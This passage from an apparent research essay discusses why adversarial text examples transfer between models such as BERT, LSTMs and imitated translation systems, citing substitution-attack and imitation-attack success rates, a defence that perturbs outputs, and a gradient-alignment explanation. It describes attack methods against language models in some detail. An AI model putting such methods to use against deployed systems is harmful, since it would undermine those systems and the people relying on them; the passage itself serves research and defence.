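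Still, replacing up to 30 percent of the words would do some damage even without such patterns. In Jin and colleagues' tests, changing randomly chosen words made BERT misclassify about 14 percent of the AG's News texts it had classified correctly, not far below the 19.7 percent for PMI rules. On MR, the gap was wider, at about 21 percent versus 45.1 percent. These comparisons are rough because the experiments used different synonyms and changed different shares of the words.

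The explanation also doesn't require the source and target models to be trained on any of the same sentences. In the imitation study, two translation models trained on separate halves of one dataset had a transfer rate of 11.5 percent. The halves come from the same talks, so they contain many of the same patterns, though the models' shared architecture may also have contributed to the transfer.

Another possibility is that examples transfer between models that respond to inputs in similar ways. The imitation study supports this too. In a simulated attack, the imitation model's translations had a BLEU score of 69.7 against the target's, higher than the 62.1 between two models trained on identical data with different random seeds. Nonsense examples transferred to the target 38 percent of the time. As a defence, the target then returned slightly different translations, chosen to mislead the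 imitation model's training. As the models' outputs grew less alike, transfer fell:

| Defence | BLEU between the two models | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7 | 38.0% |
| Weak | 63.9 | 32.5% |
| Medium | 57.8 | 29.5% |
| Strong | 53.5 | 27.0% |

The defence also made the imitation model a worse translator, which could explain some of the fall. Similar outputs also don't imply similar internal representations, and none of these text studies compares representations across models. Even for images, the evidence on representations is mixed. Wang and colleagues conclude that targeted attacks on a network's intermediate layers consistently transfer better than attacks on its final scores. In their table, one such attack has an average success rate of 37.7 percent, but two others have rates of 11.6 and 13.3 percent, below the 14.8 percent of a simple attack on the final scores.

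Adversarial examples might transfer better if they don't depend on exact wording, because small differences between models would then not spoil them. SEP-Attack therefore checks nearby versions of each text. Removing this check lowered success against BERT on AG's News only from 58.8 to 58.4 percent. However, the target sees ten texts in either case, which leaves the check little room to improve the result. A test with one attempt per text would be more informative.

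The explanation closest to the calculus of these attacks is that models have aligned gradients. If an attacker takes a small step of length ε along the source's gradient, the target's loss rises by about

ε × ‖g‖ × cos θ

where ‖g‖ is the length of the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. At a cosine of 0.3, the step achieves 30 percent of what the target's own gradient would. A fragile target with a long gradient can make up for poor alignment, which is another reason to measure a base rate.

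None of the text studies discussed here measures this alignment, which is harder to define for text. An LSTM may represent "film" by 300 numbers and BERT by 768, so the angle between their gradients is undefined. One could use HotFlip's formula to estimate the effect of the same word swaps in both models and compare the estimates. If aligned gradients explain transfer, attacks should transfer more often between models whose estimates agree more closely. The test would have to allow for curvature, because two models with the same slope at "film" can have different losses at "movie".
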